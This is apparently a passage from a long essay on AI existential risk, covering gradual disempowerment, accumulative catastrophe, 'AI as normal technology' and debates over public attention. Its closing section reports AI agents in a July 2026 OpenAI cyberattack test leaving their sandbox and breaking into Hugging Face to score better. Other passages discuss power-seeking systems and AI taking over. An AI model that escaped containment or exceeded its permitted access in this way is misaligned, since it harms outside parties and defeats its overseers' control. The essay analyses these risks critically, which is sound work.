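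The tiny numbers in the last column depend heavily on the starting level of consumption. The results in both columns fit a starting level of about 47,000, on a scale where 1 is what a person needs to stay alive. Under the cautious formula, someone that rich already has 99.998% of the greatest possible welfare, so even a huge boom adds almost nothing. If consumption starts at 100 and grows by 30% a year, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 1 in 185. This is about 470 times higher than with the richer starting point, though still far below 10%. The lower starting point therefore changes the figure of one in a hundred thousand but not the recommendation to the cautious planner.

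The logarithmic planner has odd preferences too. With growth of 30%, this planner would accept certain extinction 42 years after the takeover. One reason is the 3% discount rate, which makes welfare a century from now count about a twentieth as much as welfare today. Anyone who thinks future people matter as much as present ones will reject that trade.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that even the logarithmic planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in this world grows so fast that, even after this cut, it would recover to its starting level in about seven years. By the same formulas, the planner would also delay the boom by about eight years if the delay removed the risk.

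They conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety. The model supports part of this, since it shows that removing the risk would be worth an enormous amount on either view of welfare. But it doesn't estimate how much a given amount of research would reduce the risk, and nobody can calculate the right budget without that.

### What "existential" means if things may go well

Thorstad recalls that in 2001 Yudkowsky called reaching the singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life", because he thought it would solve many of the world's worst problems. Yudkowsky later saw human extinction as the default outcome of advanced AI. Both times he thought the event would settle humanity's future, but he changed his mind about how it would turn out.

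Calling a transition existential is therefore a claim about how much depends on it and whether anyone can reverse the result, not about how likely the bad outcome is. The description could be accurate whether the chance of catastrophe were 1% or 99%, and these would call for very different decisions. No one can decide from the description alone whether to speed up or slow down.

The claim that the arrival of AI would settle humanity's future is also stronger than it seems, because it implies that a good outcome would be permanent too. In Growiec and Prettner's model, an AI that is aligned at first can still cause extinction decades later if it isn't corrigible. Growiec also writes that humanity might live on only until another filter appears. If so, surviving the arrival of AI would not settle very much. The weaker claim that the arrival of AI could cause an existential catastrophe is easier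 to defend, and it is enough for most purposes.

People also disagree about what a good outcome would be. The best case in Growiec and Prettner's model is a rich world that a well-meaning AI runs permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki count the permanent loss of meaningful human influence as an existential outcome, even if people survive and prosper. By their standard, that best case could be a catastrophe, unless people keep real influence because the AI keeps adjusting its goals to what they want.

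Even an AI whose only goal was human welfare would need a way to combine the welfare of different people. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI maximising total welfare might create a vast population whose lives were barely worth living. One maximising average welfare might aim for a small population, and might achieve it through birth control or by killing people. Two forecasters who both give AI a 90% chance of turning out well may therefore have different outcomes in mind, and each may consider the other's a disaster.

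## Existential risk without a singularity

Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a moment when one AI system gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Anyone who watches only for that moment could miss a catastrophe that builds slowly. Many moderate harms could leave the world too fragile to survive a shock it would once have absorbed. Or people could hand over work and decisions to AI, for reasons that seem sensible each time, until they have no say in how their societies run. Neither process requires an intelligence explosion or an AI that seeks power.

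### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe comes from a single abrupt, large-scale event. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually are significant in total.

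Her example, set in 2040, is the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI-made fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through networked appliances, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% controls more than 70% of the world's wealth.

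Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI trading had already made unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications make worse errors as conditions change. Governments have too many problems at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

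Kasirzadeh analyses decisive and accumulative catastrophes by asking where a disturbance starts, how it spreads, and what amplifies it. In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligence disturbs everything it can reach, and each success makes the next easier. In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary AI systems each disturb one part of society, and the damaged parts then weaken one another.

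Her scenario still includes a sudden event, the cyberattack. It is accumulative because the same attack on a healthier world would presumably have caused a terrible month rather than a collapse. Suppose a shock large enough to cause a collapse comes once in a thousand years, and each halving of a shock's size doubles its frequency. If society's resilience falls by 10% a year for twenty years, no single year would look like a turning point, but by the end a shock an eighth as large would be enough to cause a collapse, and one comes about every 120 years.

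The scenario does not show how likely any of this is. Kasirzadeh lists many harms that could make each other worse but does not estimate how strongly, and she proposes computer simulations to find out.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that needs no trigger. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook the second reason because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy that could do without people.

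In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, which they get mostly by doing work that companies need. If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly all work, companies will no longer need people to do it, and people will lose their main source of money. A company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that does not. Companies and students will also stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes replacing people even more attractive.

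Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas needed human minds to spread, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems create, select and pass on most of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could keep spreading even while the people who hold it suffer.

Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and people did much to spread the persona, so this is at most an early hint of a culture that AI systems sustain.

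States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. The best evidence for what happens without this dependence comes from *rentier states*, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, and had automated its police and army, would need its citizens even less. Norway offers some hope, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive such revenue if they are established first.

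Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one only shifts the burden onto the healthy one. For example, the state could tax AI companies and support people who have lost their jobs. Suppose national income is 100, workers earn 60 of it, and the state taxes all income at 30%. Workers keep 42, and their taxes supply 60% of the state's revenue. Now AI doubles national income to 200, but workers earn only 20. The state collects 60 and gives people 40. With the 14 that workers keep from their wages, people now have 54, which is more than before. But three quarters of their income comes from the state, and their taxes supply only a tenth of its revenue. A general strike that would once have bankrupted the government would now have little effect on its finances.

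This is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but have less and less influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so research that makes individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent them.

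### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano had described a slow failure of this kind several years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of his story, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which leads to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A police force that uses AI to reduce recorded crime, for instance, might find it easier to discourage people from reporting crimes than to prevent them. Recorded crime would fall every year, and anyone who relied on the records would think the policy was working. Christiano wrote that failure would probably look different from the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its creators by surprise.

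In the second part, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these can come to dominate and then cause sudden breakdowns. Christiano calls the first ending a whimper and the second a bang. The first can lead to the second, because people who have relied on misleading measurements for years are poorly placed to see a breakdown coming.

### One case, step by step

Suppose that over twenty or thirty years, without any sudden jump in ability, AI becomes good enough to do nearly all the work in a rich democracy. The next table applies Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism to this case. They propose several of the indicators in the middle column.

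| What happens | What people could observe | What could still reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies give AI the work that people used to do | Workers' share of national income falls, and companies hire fewer beginners | Strikes, regulation, taxes on AI |
| The state taxes AI profits and pays citizens an income | Taxes on wages shrink as a share of revenue, while households depend more on state payments | Elections, but strikes now cost the state little |
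| Managers and officials let AI make decisions and stop training human successors | AI makes more of the major decisions in companies and ministries, and laws become too complex to read without its help | Elections, followed by years of rebuilding human skills |
| AI takes over most policing and defence | Fewer and fewer people could stop an order by refusing to carry it out | The few people who still control these systems, if they want to |
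| AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy | Food, housing and electricity cost more relative to incomes | Perhaps nothing |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter version of the same path, in which widespread use of AI displaces workers until they can't afford what they need to survive. It mainly recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. That would prevent the worst poverty, but if the state meets those needs through payments alone, the country also moves from the first row of the table to the second.

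In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people eventually couldn't undo such a change. He imagined people delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to take back the work.

By this standard, the case in the table becomes irreversible in the fourth row, when people can neither do without the systems nor force a change. If a few officials still control the automated police and army at that point, the result is tyranny rather than a loss of human control, though permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. The most painful symptom, unaffordable food and housing, appears only after the situation is irreversible, so a government that waited for it before acting would act too late.

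People could partly check for these conditions in advance. A government could run a hospital or a tax office without AI for a week to see whether the staff could still do the work. It could also count how many people would have to refuse an unlawful order for the order to fail. Neither test would give an exact date, but both would be easier than finding Altman's event horizon.

### AI as normal technology

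Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society slowly and to stay under human control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both transformed the world. They separate stages that forecasts of sudden change tend to merge. The first is the invention of new methods, such as large language models, and this is the only stage that a more capable model advances. Innovation then turns the methods into useful products, people and companies adopt the products, and their use spreads through society, which often requires new habits, organisations and laws.

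The later stages have often taken decades. Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around it. Progress is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also learned from experience, but they took over two decades because developers couldn't let them crash repeatedly in order to learn.

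Testing can also mislead. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that having used a product is very different from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The distinction matters more than the exact figures, which are now two years old.

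They doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, because people can use AI to extend their own abilities. They think an AI system's power is what matters, and that people can limit it however capable the system becomes. They therefore make two testable predictions, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that raised more money for charity than professional canvassers would not refute the second prediction, because people often give to charity willingly.

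Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the risks of accidents, deliberate misuse, and races in which companies neglect safety. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They argue that a system that took its orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because a loss of human control would do the most harm in an army.

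Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy. They acknowledge that this list resembles Kasirzadeh's, but her scenario relies on cyberattackers, while they are concerned about companies and governments that use AI to pursue their ordinary interests. They consider the results extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they added that they should have emphasised resilience (society's ability to adapt and recover) for these diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes.

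### What 2026 adds to the dispute

The American economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Their later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks they underestimate the dangers of AI but agrees with them about jobs. He notes that growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

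These figures are good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, but not against gradual disempowerment. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages also rise at first, for example because employers pay more for the tasks AI can't yet do, and then collapse before automation is complete. Both theories predict rising wages in the early years.

Thompson's disagreement is about safety. He argues that AI is abnormal because it acquires dangerous abilities that its developers didn't foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. They rely instead on better defences, such as paying people to find security flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that governments have done little to build such defences.

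In the summer of 2026, AI systems hacked outside organisations, and they did not need to be widely adopted to do so. This made it harder to defend Narayanan and Kapoor's position that risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it, and that organisations would catch misbehaviour while the stakes were low. The damage was nowhere near catastrophic, so the stakes were arguably still low, but it fell on organisations that had not chosen to take the risk.

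People who expect a fast takeoff can also reply that the feedback loop in AI research that *AI 2027* describes requires only one industry to adopt AI. AI companies can adopt new tools much faster than hospitals, since their staff build the tools and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. By October 2026, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

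Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for this possibility, writing that AI might speed up the invention of new methods without limit but that the rest of society would still change slowly. The disagreement is therefore about whether a very capable AI, or the company that owns it, could do great harm even if society has not adopted it. Figures on growth and employment are weak evidence on that question. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. She may well be right, but that would not make the essay's claims false.

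### Would people correct the course?

Gradual harm leaves time to respond, and people often do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, society moves towards disaster with hardly any opposition. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and writers' unions have already fought for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than the machine-breakers did. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI very differently, so people are unlikely to lose influence everywhere in the same way.

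Jedlička expects that anticipation of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity". It would be a break in history that superhuman machines did not cause.

He is right that the gradual scenarios need to account for resistance. But the machine-breakers lost, and strikes have worked mainly because employers needed the strikers. That need disappears in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. History therefore supports optimism about the first row or two of the table much more than about the later ones.

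How well regulation works also depends on the kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that it has worked well for aviation and self-driving cars, where everyone can see a crash and knows whose product failed. It has worked badly for social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause. A slow loss of political influence is much more like the harms of social media than a plane crash.

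More time also helps less if people become less able to use it. Suppose a society has a 10% chance each year of reversing the trend. Over thirty years, the chance that it succeeds at some point is about 96%. But if the yearly chance shrinks by a fifth each year as people lose influence, the total chance is only about 40%, however long they keep trying.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies such as mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the limits reduce profits and companies will look for ways around them. A country that restrained itself might also fall behind those that didn't. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but this describes research in early 2025 and doesn't show that a plan is impossible.

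### Would it be existential?

Civilisations have collapsed before, and people recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic does show how fast trouble can spread, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse because economies and supply chains recovered within a few years. Her scenario would be existential only if it left no surviving group able to rebuild, and nothing in it explains why that would happen. The scenario makes a better case for a global catastrophe, and Kasirzadeh herself allows for a weaker reading of her hypothesis, as a claim about catastrophic rather than existential risk.

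Gradual disempowerment better explains permanence because nothing collapses. The economy and the state keep working and keep outcompeting anyone who tries to live differently. But the step from lost influence to extinction is much less certain. It requires businesses to take land and energy that people need, and owners or governments to let them. Even owning shares in AI companies might not protect people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats also started with most of the wealth and lost their power to industrial entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats did not starve, so their example doesn't show that losing influence leads to extinction.

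Some people still put the risk of extinction very high. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result. He expects industries to automate until they can sustain an economy without people. This is a personal estimate, and the mechanism he describes doesn't by itself imply a probability that high.

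If humanity survives, whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe depends on whether losing all influence is catastrophic even for people who live well. Sienicki and Sienicki think it is, and Kulveit and colleagues agree, but others might consider such a life good.

### If an explosion came first

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion within a few years may think that slow risks won't have time to matter. For example, concerns about the tax base in 2045 would be irrelevant if a misaligned system took over in 2029.

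But even without a takeover, the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain after an intelligence explosion. They depend on AI outcompeting people at most work, and an explosion would bring that about sooner. Even if researchers solved the alignment problem and every system did what its owner wanted, companies would still compete, governments would still find AI cheaper and more reliable than officials, and citizens would still lose their bargaining power. With an explosion, the changes in the table above might take five years instead of thirty, which would leave much less time for strikes, elections and new laws.

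The slow process could also make an intelligence explosion more dangerous. Stopping a reckless project would take officials who understand the technology and a public that believes their warnings. A country that had let that understanding and trust decay for ten years would be less likely to stop it.

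## What the word does to public attention

A machine that wakes up and kills everyone makes a much better story than a slow loss of human influence. Critics of singularity talk think this affects what people worry about, though they disagree about how. Some say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Others see the singularity as an old religious hope, or fear, in technical language. Others complain that the talk helps companies that profit from seeming all-powerful, or that vivid stories of extinction crowd out more likely dangers. These are claims about how people behave, and they could be true or false whether or not a singularity is coming, so we can't settle them by arguing about growth rates.

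### Extinction and present harms

The distraction complaint became prominent in 2023, after leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that attention and money are limited. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people tend to focus on what others focus on. A law written for superintelligence may also suit today's problems badly. For example, limits on publishing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies form a monopoly.

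To show that distraction happens, a critic has to show that present harms get less attention than they otherwise would, not just a smaller share of it. Suppose 80% of news coverage of AI is about present harms. If discussion of extinction then increases total coverage tenfold and the share about present harms falls to 50%, coverage of present harms still grows more than sixfold.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, went through the distraction argument premise by premise and found little support for it. California's governor, for instance, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite a 2023 analysis which found that Google searches for AI ethics held steady or rose and that organisations working on it kept their funding. They concede that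 there are some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data may do nothing to stop a system from escaping control. Uuk is not neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The examples show that politicians haven't forgotten present harms, but not what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

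### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Researchers can make that comparison in an experiment, at least for individual readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part twice. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

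Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential risks from AI. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. If headlines about existential risks distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

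| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
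| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests and the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects.

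The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven results for immediate harms also show an increase, although only one of those is statistically significant. In Study 3, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses the threshold. Study 3 didn't reproduce it. Judging by its unadjusted P value of 0.45, Study 3 is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so the two results differ by more than chance would usually explain. This might be because Study 2 included Britons, or because its participants rated only one statement of each kind while those in Study 3 rated all of them. The average of the two results is a drop of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point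 scale, which would be a small distraction even if real.

The experiments have limits that matter more than this one number. The control group read nothing, but outside an experiment, an article about extinction takes the place of some other article. The first two studies did ask participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but the main results are all ratings. A participant can give every danger a nine, while an editor has only one front page and a parliament has a fixed number of sitting days. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor approximation of years of coverage.

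Most importantly, the participants were ordinary members of the public, so the results can't show whether a foundation moved its grants from research on bias to research on alignment, or whether legislators held fewer hearings on surveillance. To find out, somebody would have to compare grants, hearings and news coverage before and after an event such as the 2023 statement, and estimate what they would have been without it.

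A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), still calls the question contested. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experiments and the argument could both be right, because the experiments are about what readers think and the argument is about what institutions do. The surveys also predate the week in September 2026 when, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. People who had barely heard of the idea in 2024 may respond differently now.

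### An apocalypse in technical language

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared the hopes of writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. In both, a flawed world is about to give way to a perfect one, where people leave their frail bodies behind. The science journalist John Horgan is blunter in *The Singularity Cult*, which describes rich and powerful men who now want more brains, territory and life.

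Timnit Gebru, who works on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a related criticism that is more about politics than faith. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism (the T) and the singularity (the S). *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the drive to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do almost any intellectual task, has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Gebru and Torres say that the movement's discriminatory attitudes persist, and that developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can develop safety protocols for those. Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative.

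A belief isn't false just because it resembles religion or has objectionable origins. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which is valid. A doctor and a prophet who warn of a plague may sound alike, but we tell them apart by their evidence.

The comparison with religion would be stronger if it showed that people believed in the singularity regardless of evidence, because their conviction would then be no evidence about AI. Signs of this would include forecasts that fail without making the forecasters less confident, and doctrines unnecessary to the technical argument, such as eternal life. The record is mixed. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045 even though the price of computing power has fallen more slowly than he expected. But the *AI 2027* forecasters compared their predictions with events and reported that progress had been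 slower. People who worry about a feedback loop in AI research can also try to measure it, whereas no measurement could test a belief in the Last Judgement.

Richards and colleagues make a more specific comparison, with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because being wrong would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every other problem, and no evidence about its likelihood could change that. Richards and colleagues are right to reject this reasoning, but few of those who worry about AI need it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. The argument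 therefore depends on the probability, as it does with any other risk. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment, similarly argues that critics who dismiss the danger as "closer to a religion than research" overlook how people normally manage risks.

### Who profits from the warning

A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of Altman's statements as "hustles" or "pitches" and uses his singularity essay as the main example.

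El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the fear of extinction an "ideological distraction" from the power of a few companies over data and computing. He thinks this fear wastes money and political attention on rules for machines that don't exist, and persuades people to accept present harms to avoid an apocalypse. He also thinks it lets the biggest firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety, which protects them from competition and privacy law. He argued that nothing in the record up to November 2025 suggested that AI was speeding up its own development. METR's work at Anthropic makes that claim much harder to defend, but his point about corporate power doesn't depend on it.

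This criticism would be well supported if companies warned of extinction mostly when they were raising money or facing new rules, and if the warnings then brought them investment or lighter regulation. The timing alone proves little. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts kept employees from telling regulators about safety risks. That seems odd for a company that wants to advertise danger, but less odd if it wants to publicize only vague future dangers and not specific present ones.

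Company interests also differ. Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved our full attention, and a Google vice president co-wrote the *Noema* article with three others. Someone who distrusts a warning because it comes from OpenAI should be equally suspicious of reassurance from Meta.

Many of the people who warn of the danger have no stake in the industry. Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement along with the executives. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. But *Why They're Worried* (2023), a set of interviews with experts who signed the pause letter, found that they did not all share its existential fears. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, wouldn't say whether such a danger was coming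 and wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger". These interviews are evidence against a purely commercial explanation of the warnings, and against assuming that every signatory believes in the extinction risk.

### Skynet and the pool of worry

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, are more concerned with storytelling than with motives. They draw on the economist Robert Shiller, who studies how stories go viral, and the psychologist Elke Weber, who holds that people have a "finite pool of worry". Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, is a charismatic threat, unlike climate change. Agar and Vilaça fear that people worry too much about Skynet and therefore too little about climate change. They recommend "imagination insurance" for an inevitably uncertain future.

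Vivid stories about superintelligence misdirect public attention only if they make people more worried than the evidence justifies, the extra worry comes at the expense of concern about another danger, and that other danger is more serious. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a modest version of this argument, saying that the wonderful stories in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk. The stories' appeal doesn't show that the risk is small, either.

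In Hoes and Gilardi's surveys, people became more concerned about AI catastrophe without becoming clearly less concerned about AI's immediate harms. This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's risks. The surveys also asked how important other social issues were, which bears more directly on whether worry about AI displaces concern about climate change, but the main results don't include the answers.

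It is also unclear whether extinction stories hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, write that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the stories with their own lives. A story can spread quickly and fade just as quickly, so Agar and Vilaça might be right about the effect over a week but wrong about it over a decade. If surveys showed that concern about climate change fell during the panic of September 2026 and recovered afterwards, that would be good evidence for a finite pool.

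The gradual risks that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe are probably the most likely to lose public attention, since they have no villain and don't happen on a particular date. Bias and deepfakes at least have identifiable victims whom reporters can interview.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. To do better on the test, AI agents running on two of the models got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this about a week after Hugging Face reported the attack.

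Some people took the break-in as a sign of emerging superintelligence. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk declared the singularity in reply to a post about recent advances, including the break-in, and that Altman declared it too within days of OpenAI's disclosure. One of three outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed to investigate raised a more careful alarm. In Planned Obsolescence's *the hugging face attack surprised me*, the researcher called the break-in "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last one. That warning is about where AI is heading and doesn't depend on today's models being superintelligent.

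Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject the singularity reading in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They point out that the break-in left the model unchanged, because today's models don't learn while they run, and that its goal came from people, who had given it a test to solve. They blame the confusion on "anthropomorphic seduction," in which systems that talk like us make us imagine a mind at work, so a security incident sounds like an awakening. They call the case a gross failure of security governance and object to the phrase "going rogue" because it shifts blame from OpenAI's engineering to the technology.

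| | A sign of emerging superintelligence | A failure of security governance |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains best | Why the agents were able to break in | Why an outside company was exposed to them |
| Who is responsible | The AI, or technological progress in general | OpenAI, which built and ran the test |
| Suggested remedy | Slow down, and make sure that AI shares human goals | Better containment, oversight and education |
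| What it may overlook | Ordinary mistakes that people can correct | Safeguards that work today may fail against stronger models |

Each reading leaves out one of the two causes. A much weaker model in the same faulty test environment would probably have done no harm, and the same models in a sound environment would probably have stayed inside. Whoever runs a test environment is responsible when a model gets out, but how secure the environment has to be depends on what the model can do.

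The evidence favours Riemer and Peter on responsibility. A post titled *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* cites reporting that traced the break-in to a human mistake at OpenAI, and also criticises the security of Hugging Face's own database. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, argues in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the incident exposes a huge blind spot in AI policy. If people in her position thought such an incident was only a matter of time, OpenAI can hardly treat it as something nobody could have prepared for.

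The argument about frozen models is less convincing. It shows that the agents did not improve themselves during the break-in, but a feedback loop in AI research can also run through a series of frozen models, as long as each one helps people build the next.

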